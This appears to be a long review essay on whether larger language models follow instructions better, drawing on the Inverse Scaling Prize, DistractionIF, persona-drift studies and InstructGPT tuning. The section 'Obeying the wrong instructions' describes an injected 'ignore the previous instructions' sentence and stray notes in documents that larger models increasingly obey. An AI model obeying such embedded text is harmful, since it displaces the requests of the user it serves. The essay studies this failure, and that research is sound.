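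| Parameters | Choose a wrong option | Reverse the sentiment | Double the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 71–96% | 94–98% | 60–61% |
| 2 billion | 84–98% | 84–94% | 22–24% |
| 4 billion | 31–81% | 29–37% | 20–30% |
| 9 billion | 16–25% | 20–57% | 4–6% |
| 27 billion | 0.5–4% | 2–9% | 1–18% |

The smallest model judged sentiment well, with 82 to 93% of its normal answers correct, but it almost never reversed its answers when asked to. The largest model nearly always did. This is a large improvement on the kind of failure in which a model does its usual task instead of what the user asked for.

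The main exception is MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems. The failure rate rose from 5% at 9 billion parameters to 18% at 27 billion, even though the larger model solved more of the problems when asked normally (97%, compared with 78%). Perhaps the habit of stating the plain answer is stronger when the problem is easy. But the set is small and the result varied a good deal with the wording, so the rise might not appear in a larger test.

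The doubling task is also the weakest of the three as a measure of instruction following. Any number other than the original answer counts as compliance, so a model that tries to double the answer and gets it wrong still receives full credit. On MultiArith, the 2-billion-parameter model's compliance rate is based on only about 11 problems, because the model could solve so few.

Medium-sized models were very sensitive to phrasing. When the 9-billion-parameter model had to reverse the sentiment of sentences from financial news, its failure rate varied by more than 80 percentage points depending on the wording. At 27 billion parameters, the difference had almost disappeared. This fits an argument in nostalgebraist's 2021 essay that larger models get better at guessing which task a prompt is meant to set, and that people mistake this for getting better at the task itself. Such guessing makes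 the results of an arithmetic test harder to interpret, but it is part of the skill of following instructions, so the larger model's gain counts as an improvement in that skill.

All five models were instruction-tuned, so the study shows that size helps tuned models follow instructions, but not whether it would help without tuning. The study also covers only one model family, with written reasoning switched off.

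*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of size. It compares Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same 36 trillion tokens, before and after post-training. The models had to track an arrangement of letters through a series of swaps and write down each new arrangement. The experimenters then altered one written arrangement and checked whether the model continued from the altered version or returned to the correct one. Larger models continued from the altered version more often, both before and after post-training.

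Pretraining at a larger size seems to make a model rely more on the text in its context. That should help it follow instructions, although relying on its own notes is different from obeying a user. This reliance also has a drawback, since a model that faithfully continues from a planted mistake gets the wrong answer.

Commercial model families show a similar pattern, though the comparisons are less controlled. *The Instruction Gap* counted 848 broken instructions for GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, and 660 for GPT-5 at its medium setting. GPT-5 nano still did better than DeepSeek R1, which broke 1,061, so in this test the difference between developers was larger than the difference between sizes.

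Small models' scores also seem to drop the most when a request contains many constraints. Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-5 nano and the newer GPT-5.5 both scored close to 1 on documents with few constraints. With the most constraints, GPT-5 nano fell to between 0.2 and 0.5, while GPT-5.5 stayed above 0.7. The two models belong to different generations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that gap is due to size.

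### Staying in character for a hundred rounds

Some instructions apply to a whole conversation rather than a single decision. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. At ten points they branched off to ask test questions. Some checked whether the model was still in character, and others gave it new instructions, such as to use at least four different coordinating conjunctions.

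The models gradually drifted back to their ordinary manner, and they did so faster when the user wanted practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user interviewed the character. Even the longest conversations fit within each model's context window, so the drift was not caused by a lack of room. Playing a character also made the models worse at following other instructions.

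Larger models drifted less than smaller ones from the same family, and playing a character harmed their instruction following less. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared three pairs: Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion, and Llama-Nemotron with 8 and 49 billion. Both effects remained statistically significant even in the largest models tested, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers conclude that scaling alone is insufficient.

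Their data don't quite support that, because two sizes per family can show that a gap is shrinking but not whether it will keep shrinking or level off. The largest model of known size had 49 billion parameters, while some models have a trillion or more. Anyone who trusts scale would expect a 49-billion-parameter model to have improved but still have the problem. A better point for the sceptics is that models of every size, even the largest, lost their character faster when they had practical work to do.

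### Alexander, Marcus and the pictures

Alexander's argument for size relies on history rather than on comparisons of matched models. In *My Bet* he predicted that OpenAI would fix the faults of its image generator DALL-E 2 with a successor that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". A reader named Vitor replied that the faults arose because DALL-E 2 had no internal model of the world, and bet $100 that they would persist.

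The terms were generous to Alexander. A model could make ten pictures for each of the five prompts, and it passed a prompt if at least one picture was right in every detail. Alexander needed a model to pass three prompts by June 2025. A model that drew a scene correctly only 7% of the time would pass that prompt about half the time.

Scott Alexander claimed victory in his image generation bet after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Professional data labellers at Surge AI disagreed, judging that Imagen had satisfied one of the five prompts. Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* described Surge's next round of judging, in January 2024. Nine out of ten pictures of a cat in a top hat satisfied the judges, but DALL-E 3 could not put a bell on a llama's tail or a key in a raven's mouth. These clustered errors look more like trouble with particular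 combinations than random slips. Chen also doubted that the bet measured much, because the prompts weren't very detailed.

In June 2025, GPT-4o did much better than the bet required. According to *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the model drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, and Gwern Branwen, the agreed judge, ruled in Alexander's favour.

Marcus thought this success reflected a patch for known examples rather than a general ability, and he meant his stage picture with the three-headed bear to show the difference. GPT-4o also failed to spot the mistakes when he had it check its own pictures. But he reported that it correctly drew another odd scene, a scientist at a nightclub holding up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. That scene was not one of the five in the bet, so training on the published prompts cannot fully explain the improvement.

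Image generators have since done much more than the bet required. Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. In a 2022 essay, Marcus had made the horse riding an astronaut a standard example of what image generators couldn't do. The model also added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". A single picture proves little about reliability, and the horse and the pelican are both well-known tests by now, but combining them was a new request.

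Alexander was right that the failures on the critics' lists would disappear within a few years, but Marcus was also right that similar new ones would appear. GPT-5.5, for example, fails most of Vasileva's writing requests once they contain seven constraints. Still, failures have become harder to find. In 2020, half a sentence was enough to make GPT-2 fail, while causing a failure now tends to take many requirements at once.

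In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, and suggested that breaking GPT-4 might take three paragraphs instead of one. He still offered to bet that he and his collaborator Ernest Davis could find plenty of failures within a day. He and Alexander therefore disagreed mainly about how to interpret the results. Alexander treats rarer failures as progress towards real understanding, while Marcus treats any remaining failures as signs that the model has no understanding. Marcus answered "Probably so" to the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, which a run of good pictures cannot settle.

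### Which repairs came from size

The history shows that later models do better. It is much weaker evidence that they do better because they are larger.

Alexander's text examples don't directly test instruction following, because the nine prompts that GPT-2 failed were openings for the model to continue. When GPT-2 continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole", it made a poor guess, but there was no instruction to follow.

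The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the strongest evidence in this history that size helps. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many, and even Marcus agreed that it was better. Alexander ran the prompts on a newer model, so his test didn't measure that step. He took the model to be a bigger GPT-3, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. If Marcus was right, its score of four and a half out of six is mainly evidence that post-training helps.

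The improvement was also probably smaller than that score suggests. Davis ran the newer model on the full set of questions from which Alexander had taken his six, including those the original GPT-3 had got right. The newer model gave fewer absurd answers and correctly answered some questions the original had missed, but it did worse on others, which Alexander could not have found by retesting only past failures.

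Some failures went away without any change to the model. When Alexander gave the newer GPT-3 the opening of a story about keys left in a pub, it wrote that the keys were now in the narrator's purse. When he asked a similar question directly, with "Q:" and "A:" labels, it correctly answered that the keys were on the table in the bar.

The picture bet is better evidence about instructions, since each prompt listed things that had to appear together, but it is poor evidence about size. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on more detailed captions, which teach a model more about how words relate to the parts of a picture. GPT-4o then built images piece by piece in sequence, whereas DALL-E had started from random noise and gradually removed it. OpenAI has not published the size of either model. Alexander won on the date, but the bet did not involve a test of a successor that was bigger and otherwise the same.

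Other gains came from having the model reason before answering, without extra parameters. In *The Instruction Gap*, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,202 instructions without written reasoning and 1,094 with it, a reduction of 9%. *CIFE* (2025), which tested 14 models on programming tasks with added requirements, found that IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 met more of the requirements when it reasoned first.

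The Qwen3.5 results are therefore the strongest evidence that size helps, but those models had all learned to follow instructions in post-training. Alexander's forecast for the remaining failures doesn't depend on size alone either. He thinks GPT-4o's difficulty drawing his harder fox picture will be solved when models can draw part of a scene, check the prompt and then draw the rest. He expects that skill to come from scaling and training, from developers adding it by hand, or from some mixture of the two.

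## Failures that persist or worsen as models grow

The larger Qwen3.5 models in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* were far better at setting a habit aside when an instruction required it. But size can also strengthen habits, because a larger model learns the patterns in its training text more thoroughly. An instruction that conflicts with one of those patterns is then harder for the model to follow.

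Suppose a user asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The next word should be "heavy", but the proverb ends in "fonder". Without the instruction, a small model that has barely learned the proverb might give "fonder" four times the probability of "heavy". If the instruction multiplies the odds of "heavy" by ten, "heavy" becomes more likely, by 10 to 4. A larger model that has memorized the proverb might start at 10,000 to 1 in favour of "fonder". Even if the instruction then multiplies the odds of "heavy" by 1,000, "fonder" is still ten times as likely.

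The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model can respond more strongly to instructions in general and still follow this one less often. The result depends on which grows more with model size, the influence of the instruction or that of the proverb.

Larger models memorize more of their training data. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, cite an experiment in which models ten times larger memorized roughly 19% more. Models memorize repeated text much more readily than text that appears once, which makes proverbs and famous quotations especially hard to override.

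### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The "heavy" request comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted 99 tasks, and 11 won prizes. The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, some of which entrants could not access. This made it harder to win with a task that exploited the quirks of one model family.

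Most of the models had only been pretrained, so the contest came close to testing scale alone. A "larger" model here is one trained with more computation, whether from more parameters or more text. The tasks were easy for people. When the organisers had paid workers answer samples of each task, they gave the intended answer at least 98% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for the declines:

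| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the prompt | 4 | The prompt redefines π as 462, but the model gives its first digit as 3 |
| The model imitates human mistakes | 1 | The model rejects a valid argument that people often get wrong |
| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | Asked what a beagle is not, the model picks "dog" |
| Examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | 2 | The model judges a bet by its outcome instead of its odds |

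The tasks were sorted by cause only after the results were known, so the proposed causes are hypotheses. Only about half of the tasks ask a model to carry out an unusual instruction. The rest mainly test skills such as logic or arithmetic.

Memo Trap, the task with the altered quotations, is one of the clearest tests of instruction following. It has 936 requests, each with two possible endings, and a model succeeds on a request if it gives the requested ending a higher probability than the memorized one. Guessing would succeed half the time. Most model families got steadily worse as they grew. Two improved slightly at their largest sizes, but both had started above chance and still ended below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model.

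McKenzie and colleagues point out a flaw in the test. A model that chooses "fonder" might be starting a longer ending that would follow the instruction, such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy". That seems unlikely to explain a decline across so many model families.

In a related task, models must repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. Given a sentence with "prios" in place of "priors", larger models corrected the spelling more often. Surprisingly, accuracy fell more with size in two model families that had gone through post-training. Perhaps the people who rated responses during training preferred correct spelling.

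The organisers offered a $100,000 grand prize and second prizes of $20,000 but awarded none of them, because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure it described would matter in real use.

### Curves that turn upward again

The organisers released the winning tasks before their full paper appeared, and Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google tried them on larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports results for four sizes of PaLM, from 1 to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest.

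On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell as the models grew and then rose again at larger sizes, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Performance still declined on four tasks and improved steadily on one.

Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn the wrong task first. On the question of what a beagle is not, a small model might guess. A medium-sized model might know that a beagle is a dog but miss the "not", and so confidently pick the wrong answer. A large model might handle both. On this account, a falling score can mean that a model has learned only part of a skill.

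The team did not test this explanation, and it fits some tasks better than others. McKenzie and colleagues accept that it could explain why models recover on tasks that resemble an easier task or include misleading examples. They find it harder to predict how scale will affect tasks involving memorized text. A larger model might learn when to give the prompt more weight than its training, or it might rely on its training even more.

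The recovery was also weaker than "U-shaped" suggests. Wei and colleagues counted Memo Trap, the exact-repetition task and the negated questions among the six U-shaped tasks. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on all three. On the negated questions, even the best PaLM model was close to chance. Because only four model sizes were tested, an upturn may depend on a single model.

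A better prompt often helped. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the four declining curves became flat or U-shaped. Adding written reasoning to the example brought accuracy on the logic task close to 100% at every size. On Memo Trap, the reasoning helped every model with at least 8 billion parameters, although the largest did slightly worse than the second largest.

Some of these failures no longer appear in later models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran nine of the winning tasks on three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three scored above 98% on the logic task, on which many of the larger models in the contest had scored near zero. On Memo Trap, more reasoning improved the scores of the two OpenAI models, but Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped with extended reasoning. All three reasoning models also had different training from the models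 in the contest.

### Obeying the wrong instructions

A model can also fail because it has become better at recognising instructions. It needs to recognise instructions in text and work out whether they come from someone it should obey. If its ability to recognise instructions improves faster than its ability to judge their source, the model will follow more instructions that it should have ignored.

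Suppose a small model detects 20% of the stray requests in a document and follows all of those, so it fails on 20% of all the requests. A medium-sized model that detects 90% and follows half of those fails on 45%. A large model that detects every request but follows only one in twenty fails on 5%. The medium-sized model is better than the small one at both detecting stray requests and not following the ones it detects, but it fails more than twice as often.

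One of the contest's winning tasks showed the first part of this pattern. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalize a series of sentences and not to follow any instructions inside them. The last sentence is an instruction to ignore the previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. The smallest models did badly because they could not copy reliably. Somewhat larger models copied the sentence correctly, but performance fell again as still larger models began to follow the embedded instruction. McKenzie and colleagues measured only the loss on the correct response, so part of this drop may reflect more confidence in wrong answers rather than more wrong answers.

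The planted order imitates an attack, but ordinary documents also contain text that looks like instructions. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) test how models handle such text with DistractionIF, which includes tasks like translating a document, polishing its prose or extracting names and dates. Each document contains three stray notes, such as a reminder to revise a paragraph or a remark about the output format. To pass, a model must do the task, ignore all three notes and keep to the right format.

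Without written reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 65.97% of the tests, while the largest, with 235 billion, passed 37.6%. Passing a test required meeting all five criteria, which magnifies the difference. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, the pass rate on each would have fallen from about 92% to 82%. That is still a real decline, whereas the Qwen3.5 results improved with size.

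Those two models differ in design as well as size. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (22 billion out of 235 billion), while the smallest uses all of them. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of size and design. Written reasoning lowered the scores of the Qwen3 models that use all their parameters (up to 32 billion), but raised those of all three mixture-of-experts models.

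To look for a cause, Su and colleagues took 131 cases in which the largest model had failed every criterion. For each of the other models, they compared the perplexity of these bad answers with that of good answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so a lower value means more predictable text. The bad answers had 2.24 times the perplexity of the good ones for the smallest model, but only 1.30 times at 32 billion parameters.

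Su and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models distinguish less sharply between doing the task and obeying the notes. But the gap may also be narrower because a Qwen3 model wrote all the bad answers, which could be more predictable to larger Qwen3 models that write in a similar way. The good answers were also more predictable on average for every model, so the ratio alone doesn't explain why the models obeyed the notes.

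Su and colleagues reversed much of the damage by training the 8-billion-parameter model further, using reinforcement learning on 2,000 practice documents. Its pass rate rose by 15.5 percentage points when the task was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, by 12 points when the task and document were in the same message, and by 2.9 points when the task came in a later message. Averaged over the three arrangements, its pass rate rose from 59% to 69%. This put it ahead of the smallest model, which is a thirteenth of its size and had been less distractible before the training. Its scores on two general tests of instruction following did not get worse.

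### When earlier answers contradict the instruction

Patterns that compete with an instruction can come from the conversation as well as from the training text. In the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues, mistakes in the record of a model's earlier work made new mistakes more likely. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested a more extreme case, in which every earlier answer in the record broke the instruction.

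In one version, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA". The experimenters then insert between one and 50 exchanges in which the model appears to have answered "EU", and ask a new question. The model can either follow the instruction and answer "USA" or follow the pattern and answer "EU". Other versions require a full response, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French.

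Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models with 16 instructions. When the answer was a fixed word or sentence, the models' average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%. After just three contrary answers, only six of the 13 still followed it more than half the time. Size was a poor guide to which models would hold out:

| Model | Parameters | Followed instruction, fixed answers | Followed instruction, full responses |
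|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 99% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 89% | 57% |
| Hermes 4 | 70 billion | 2% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 26% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 8% | 38% |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 4% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 1% | 32% |

Three models with the same number of parameters span almost the entire range of results. Within the Gemma and Qwen3 families, the larger model did worse on fixed answers, but the differences are too uncertain and the pairs too few to establish a trend. Scores on a test of hard science questions didn't predict resistance on fixed answers either.

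Models usually did better with full responses than with fixed one-word answers. A follow-up on three models suggests that varied wording in the earlier answers made the difference, since a single repeated word gives a model an exact pattern to copy. Most real conversations contain varied answers, so the problem is probably less severe in ordinary use than the fixed-answer results suggest.

A model's training also affected which instructions it followed. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-answer instructions 87% of the time when the required answer was true or in line with its training, such as "The earth is round" or "I love being helpful", but only 6% of the time when the required answer was the opposite. These failures resemble those on the contest's strong-prior tasks, except that some of them probably come from post-training, not memorized text.

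Written reasoning helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tried it on. On full responses, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57% to 92%, and Hermes 4's rose from 4% to 60%. In some of the remaining failures, Hermes 4 reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

Copying the pattern may not always be a mistake. If a user asks for "USA", gets "EU" 50 times and carries on without complaint, a person in the model's place might reasonably conclude that the user no longer cares. Camassa and Shiller call the set-up artificial. Their results show that models differ widely in how they weigh an instruction against a precedent, and that bigger models don't reliably give the instruction more weight.

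### Wrong answers that a shorter reply would fix

When a large model does worse than a small one, it may still have the ability the test is meant to measure. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 ordinary test questions in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion.

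Hakim suspected that the large models were introducing errors by writing too much. He gave the 115 questions to three small and four large models again, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that demanded a brief answer. With the ordinary prompt, the large models got 40.2% right and the small ones 84.4%, a gap of 44.2 percentage points. With the brief-answer prompt, the large models rose to 66.5% and the small ones fell by about three points, which cut the gap to 14.8 points.

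The new prompt gave no help with the content, so the large models must have been able to answer many of the questions they had got wrong. They also followed the new instruction well, shortening their answers by 60%, compared with 15% for the small models. The large models overtook the small ones on the mathematics questions and one of the two science sets.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Those two reversals involve only 24 questions. Hakim also selected the 115 questions because small models did better on them, and some of those wins were probably lucky and would fade in any retest. He chose the large models partly because they seemed especially prone to overlong answers, and he describes the reduction as an upper bound.

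The brief prompts changed the answer format as well as the length. For most multiple-choice questions, the ordinary prompt specified no format, and the grading program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice. The brief prompt asked for a letter and one sentence, so some of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to grade. The results on the reading questions are consistent with this. Their ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and asking for brevity didn't reduce the deficit at all. Whether the improvement came from brevity or easier grading, the large models' low scores did not show that they lacked the knowledge.

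Longer answers can help for the same reason in other settings. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined models that take both images and text, and found 375 cases, a minority of all the comparisons, in which a smaller model beat a larger one on a particular type of question. When the experimenters asked for step-by-step reasoning, the larger model's typical deficit disappeared, and in 101 cases it did better than the smaller one. Selection probably exaggerates this recovery too, but a clear deficit remained in 96 cases, about a quarter, after both the change of prompt and the retest.

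### A task that children master at about seven

Pouring water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one raises the water level but doesn't change the amount. Many children grasp this principle, which psychologists call conservation of quantity, at about seven. Testing models on it allows a direct comparison with children, though the test measures physical understanding, not instruction following.

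*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 112 models on frames from short videos in which someone poured liquid, spread out coins, moved straws or reshaped playdough. The models had to judge whether the quantity had stayed the same. Each video had a matching version in which the quantity did change. Six people who tried a sample of the questions averaged 98%. The models' averages ranged from about 20% to 69%, and guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Only three models got both versions of a scene right more than a third of the time.

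Model size explained only about 2% of the variation in accuracy between models when the quantity stayed the same (R² = 0.019). This is weaker evidence against scaling than it appears, because most of the models favoured the answer "same" whatever the video showed. Models gave that answer even more often when Luo and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones. A high score on unchanged quantities could therefore reflect this bias rather than an understanding of the scene.

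The videos in which the quantity changed are more informative, because a model that always answers "same" fails them. Larger models tended to do better on these videos, with size explaining about 24% of the variation. Luo and colleagues suspect that larger models are just more inclined to answer that something has changed, but that alone should have lowered their accuracy on unchanged quantities, which stayed roughly level. The size comparison only included models with up to 76 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much further the largest models would improve.

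## What training on instructions adds to size

A pretrained model may follow one essay question with another. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a model continues a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe. Suppose that in the training text such a request is followed by another request 60% of the time, by a recipe 30% of the time and by something else 10% of the time. If the continuation counts as a single prediction, the lowest possible loss is 0.90, which a model reaches by matching those probabilities exactly. A more helpful model that gave the recipe a probability of 90% and split the rest evenly would have a loss of 2.13. Pretraining would push that model back towards asking for cake, and extra parameters and text would only bring its probabilities closer to 60%, 30% and 10%.

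A user can work around this by making the prompt look like text that an answer usually follows. That is probably why GPT-3 gave the right location for the lost keys when Alexander labelled his question "Q:" and left a space after "A:". Post-training changes the model so that it answers without this formatting.

### How the training works

OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in 2022, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the procedure. It began with instruction tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to requests, some from customers and some that the contractors made up, which produced about 13,000 examples. The model read each request and predicted the contractor's response one token at a time. Training minimized

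loss = −log p(response | instruction)

Training on instructions uses the same loss as pretraining, but the text is different. A response follows every request in this text, so a model lowers its loss by making responses to requests more likely.

Instruction tuning is an imprecise way to teach constraints. If a 300-token essay must avoid the letter "e", a single "the" makes the whole essay fail, but it affects the prediction of only one token in 300. The model also sees only good responses, and these don't show which mistakes would matter most.

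OpenAI next used human preferences. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each response a score, r, such that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability is 73%. With a three-point lead it is 95%.

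InstructGPT then wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts that came with no human answers or rankings. The reward model scored these responses, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score when the model's probabilities moved far from those of the instruction-tuned version, because a model optimized too hard for the score can produce responses that the reward model overrates.

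One broken rule can sharply lower the score for a whole response, but only if the raters notice it. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on which response was better only 73% of the time. If they tend to overlook a fourth paragraph in an essay that should have three, the reward model will learn not to penalize it.

For some requests, such as problems with known answers or the ban on "e", developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the result. In a common version, the model writes several responses to each prompt, the program scores each response 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. If two essays out of eight avoid the letter, the average is 0.25, so training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely.

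If all eight essays fail, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while a model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 83% chance. This kind of training therefore works best on tasks a model already completes occasionally. Larger models can occasionally complete more tasks, which is one reason to expect them to gain more from it.

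### Small tuned models and large untuned ones

InstructGPT is the best-known evidence that size cannot replace training on instructions. People preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The two models had the same basic design, and people still preferred the smaller one's responses when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples.

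At equal size, people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 the prompt with examples reduced that to 71%, so a good prompt provided part of the benefit of the training. These figures measure which response people liked better overall, and people can prefer a response that breaks an explicit constraint. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints better, such as a limit of two paragraphs, but Ouyang and colleagues combined the results for all model sizes on that measure.

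The test prompts could have favoured InstructGPT, because many came from people already using an earlier version of it. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though more than 96% of its training examples were in English.

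Google had already found that the benefit of tuning depends on size. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 existing datasets rewritten as instructions, and called the result FLAN. They tested the model on a type of task, such as translation, only after leaving that whole type out of the training. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

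Wei, Bosma and colleagues trained models of five sizes on instructions. The training improved performance on types of task it had left out for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggest that learning about 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had room left to learn what an instruction is. They didn't test this explanation directly.

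A model trained on the same inputs and outputs with the instructions removed did much worse on new types of task, so the gain from instruction tuning did not come only from extra training. Tuning also helped little on tasks already written as a passage to finish, where the tuned model beat the untuned one on only three of seven. That makes sense if tuning mainly corrects the mismatch between continuing a text and carrying out a request.

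FLAN and InstructGPT used different tests, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Instruction training made FLAN's small models worse at types of task left out of that training, but it helped an InstructGPT model with just 1.3 billion parameters on new requests from the same source as its training data.

The choice of examples also mattered. When OpenAI tuned the full-sized GPT-3 on FLAN's data, people preferred InstructGPT's responses to the resulting model's 78% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that FLAN's datasets focus on tasks that are easy to grade, such as classifying text. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

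On some instructions, size made nearly all the difference. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT models on removing offensive words from a sentence:

| Approximate parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

A small tuned model could please people more than GPT-3 did and still barely be able to make this simple edit. Tuning makes a model more likely to attempt what the user asked for, but the attempt fails if the model lacks the skill.

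### Whether tuning only brings out what was there

Proponents of scaling can reply to the InstructGPT result that a pretrained model may already be able to follow instructions, and that tuning only teaches it which of its many ways of writing to use. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, the ability to follow instructions comes mostly from pretraining, and instruction tuning makes only a small final adjustment.

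Hewitt and colleagues found surprising support for it. They trained two pretrained models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on a single narrow task. One version used only 571 poems, each paired with an instruction to write a poem with its title. They then gave the models ordinary requests and had another language model compare each model's responses with those of a copy of the same pretrained model tuned on 1,030 varied instructions. A model as good as that copy would win 50% of the comparisons.

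| Further training | Wins, Llama-2-7B | Wins, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short computer programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Varied responses without their instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |

When a user asked the poetry-trained Llama model how the US states got their names, it answered in prose. The chess-trained models were the exception and replied to almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that these models learned to begin their responses too rigidly because nearly all chess games open in one of a few ways.

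The models in the last row were trained on good responses without the requests that had prompted them, and they still came close to the fully tuned copies. This is more striking than the result for the poems. The models must have learned in pretraining which responses go with which requests.

A direct test supports this. Before tuning, Llama gave the right response to a request a higher probability than the response to some other request 80% of the time, compared with 77% after tuning. But it gave even higher probabilities to continuations that were not responses at all. Hewitt and colleagues corrected much of this without training, using three handwritten rules that gradually raised the probability of ending the response, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens. With these rules, Llama won 24% of the time.

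Web pages may contain examples written for instruction tuning, so the models may already have had some of this training. But OLMo behaved much like Llama even though its developers did not deliberately include such examples, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These experiments are good evidence that pretraining teaches models how to answer a request. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model keeps to exactly three paragraphs, because the judge compared the general quality of responses. Such a judge can even prefer the less accurate model. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,000 general-purpose examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. On maths problems, the judge preferred the general-purpose copy's answers 84% of the time, although only 15% of them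 were correct, compared with 47% of the maths-trained copy's answers.

Raghavendra and colleagues used tests with objective answers, including one that checks by program whether a model has followed its instructions. They trained models on up to 10,000 examples and found that scores rose roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for the model and task. If b were 10, ten times as many examples would raise the score by about a quarter. The fit was looser for instruction following than for maths or code, and the formula has to fail at some point because no score can exceed 100%.

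Raghavendra and colleagues found that in maths and multi-step questions, the first 100 examples fixed most of the style and format errors, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with thousands more examples. Larger models also gained more from additional examples than smaller ones from the same family, though the researchers could do only a few training runs at 70 billion parameters.

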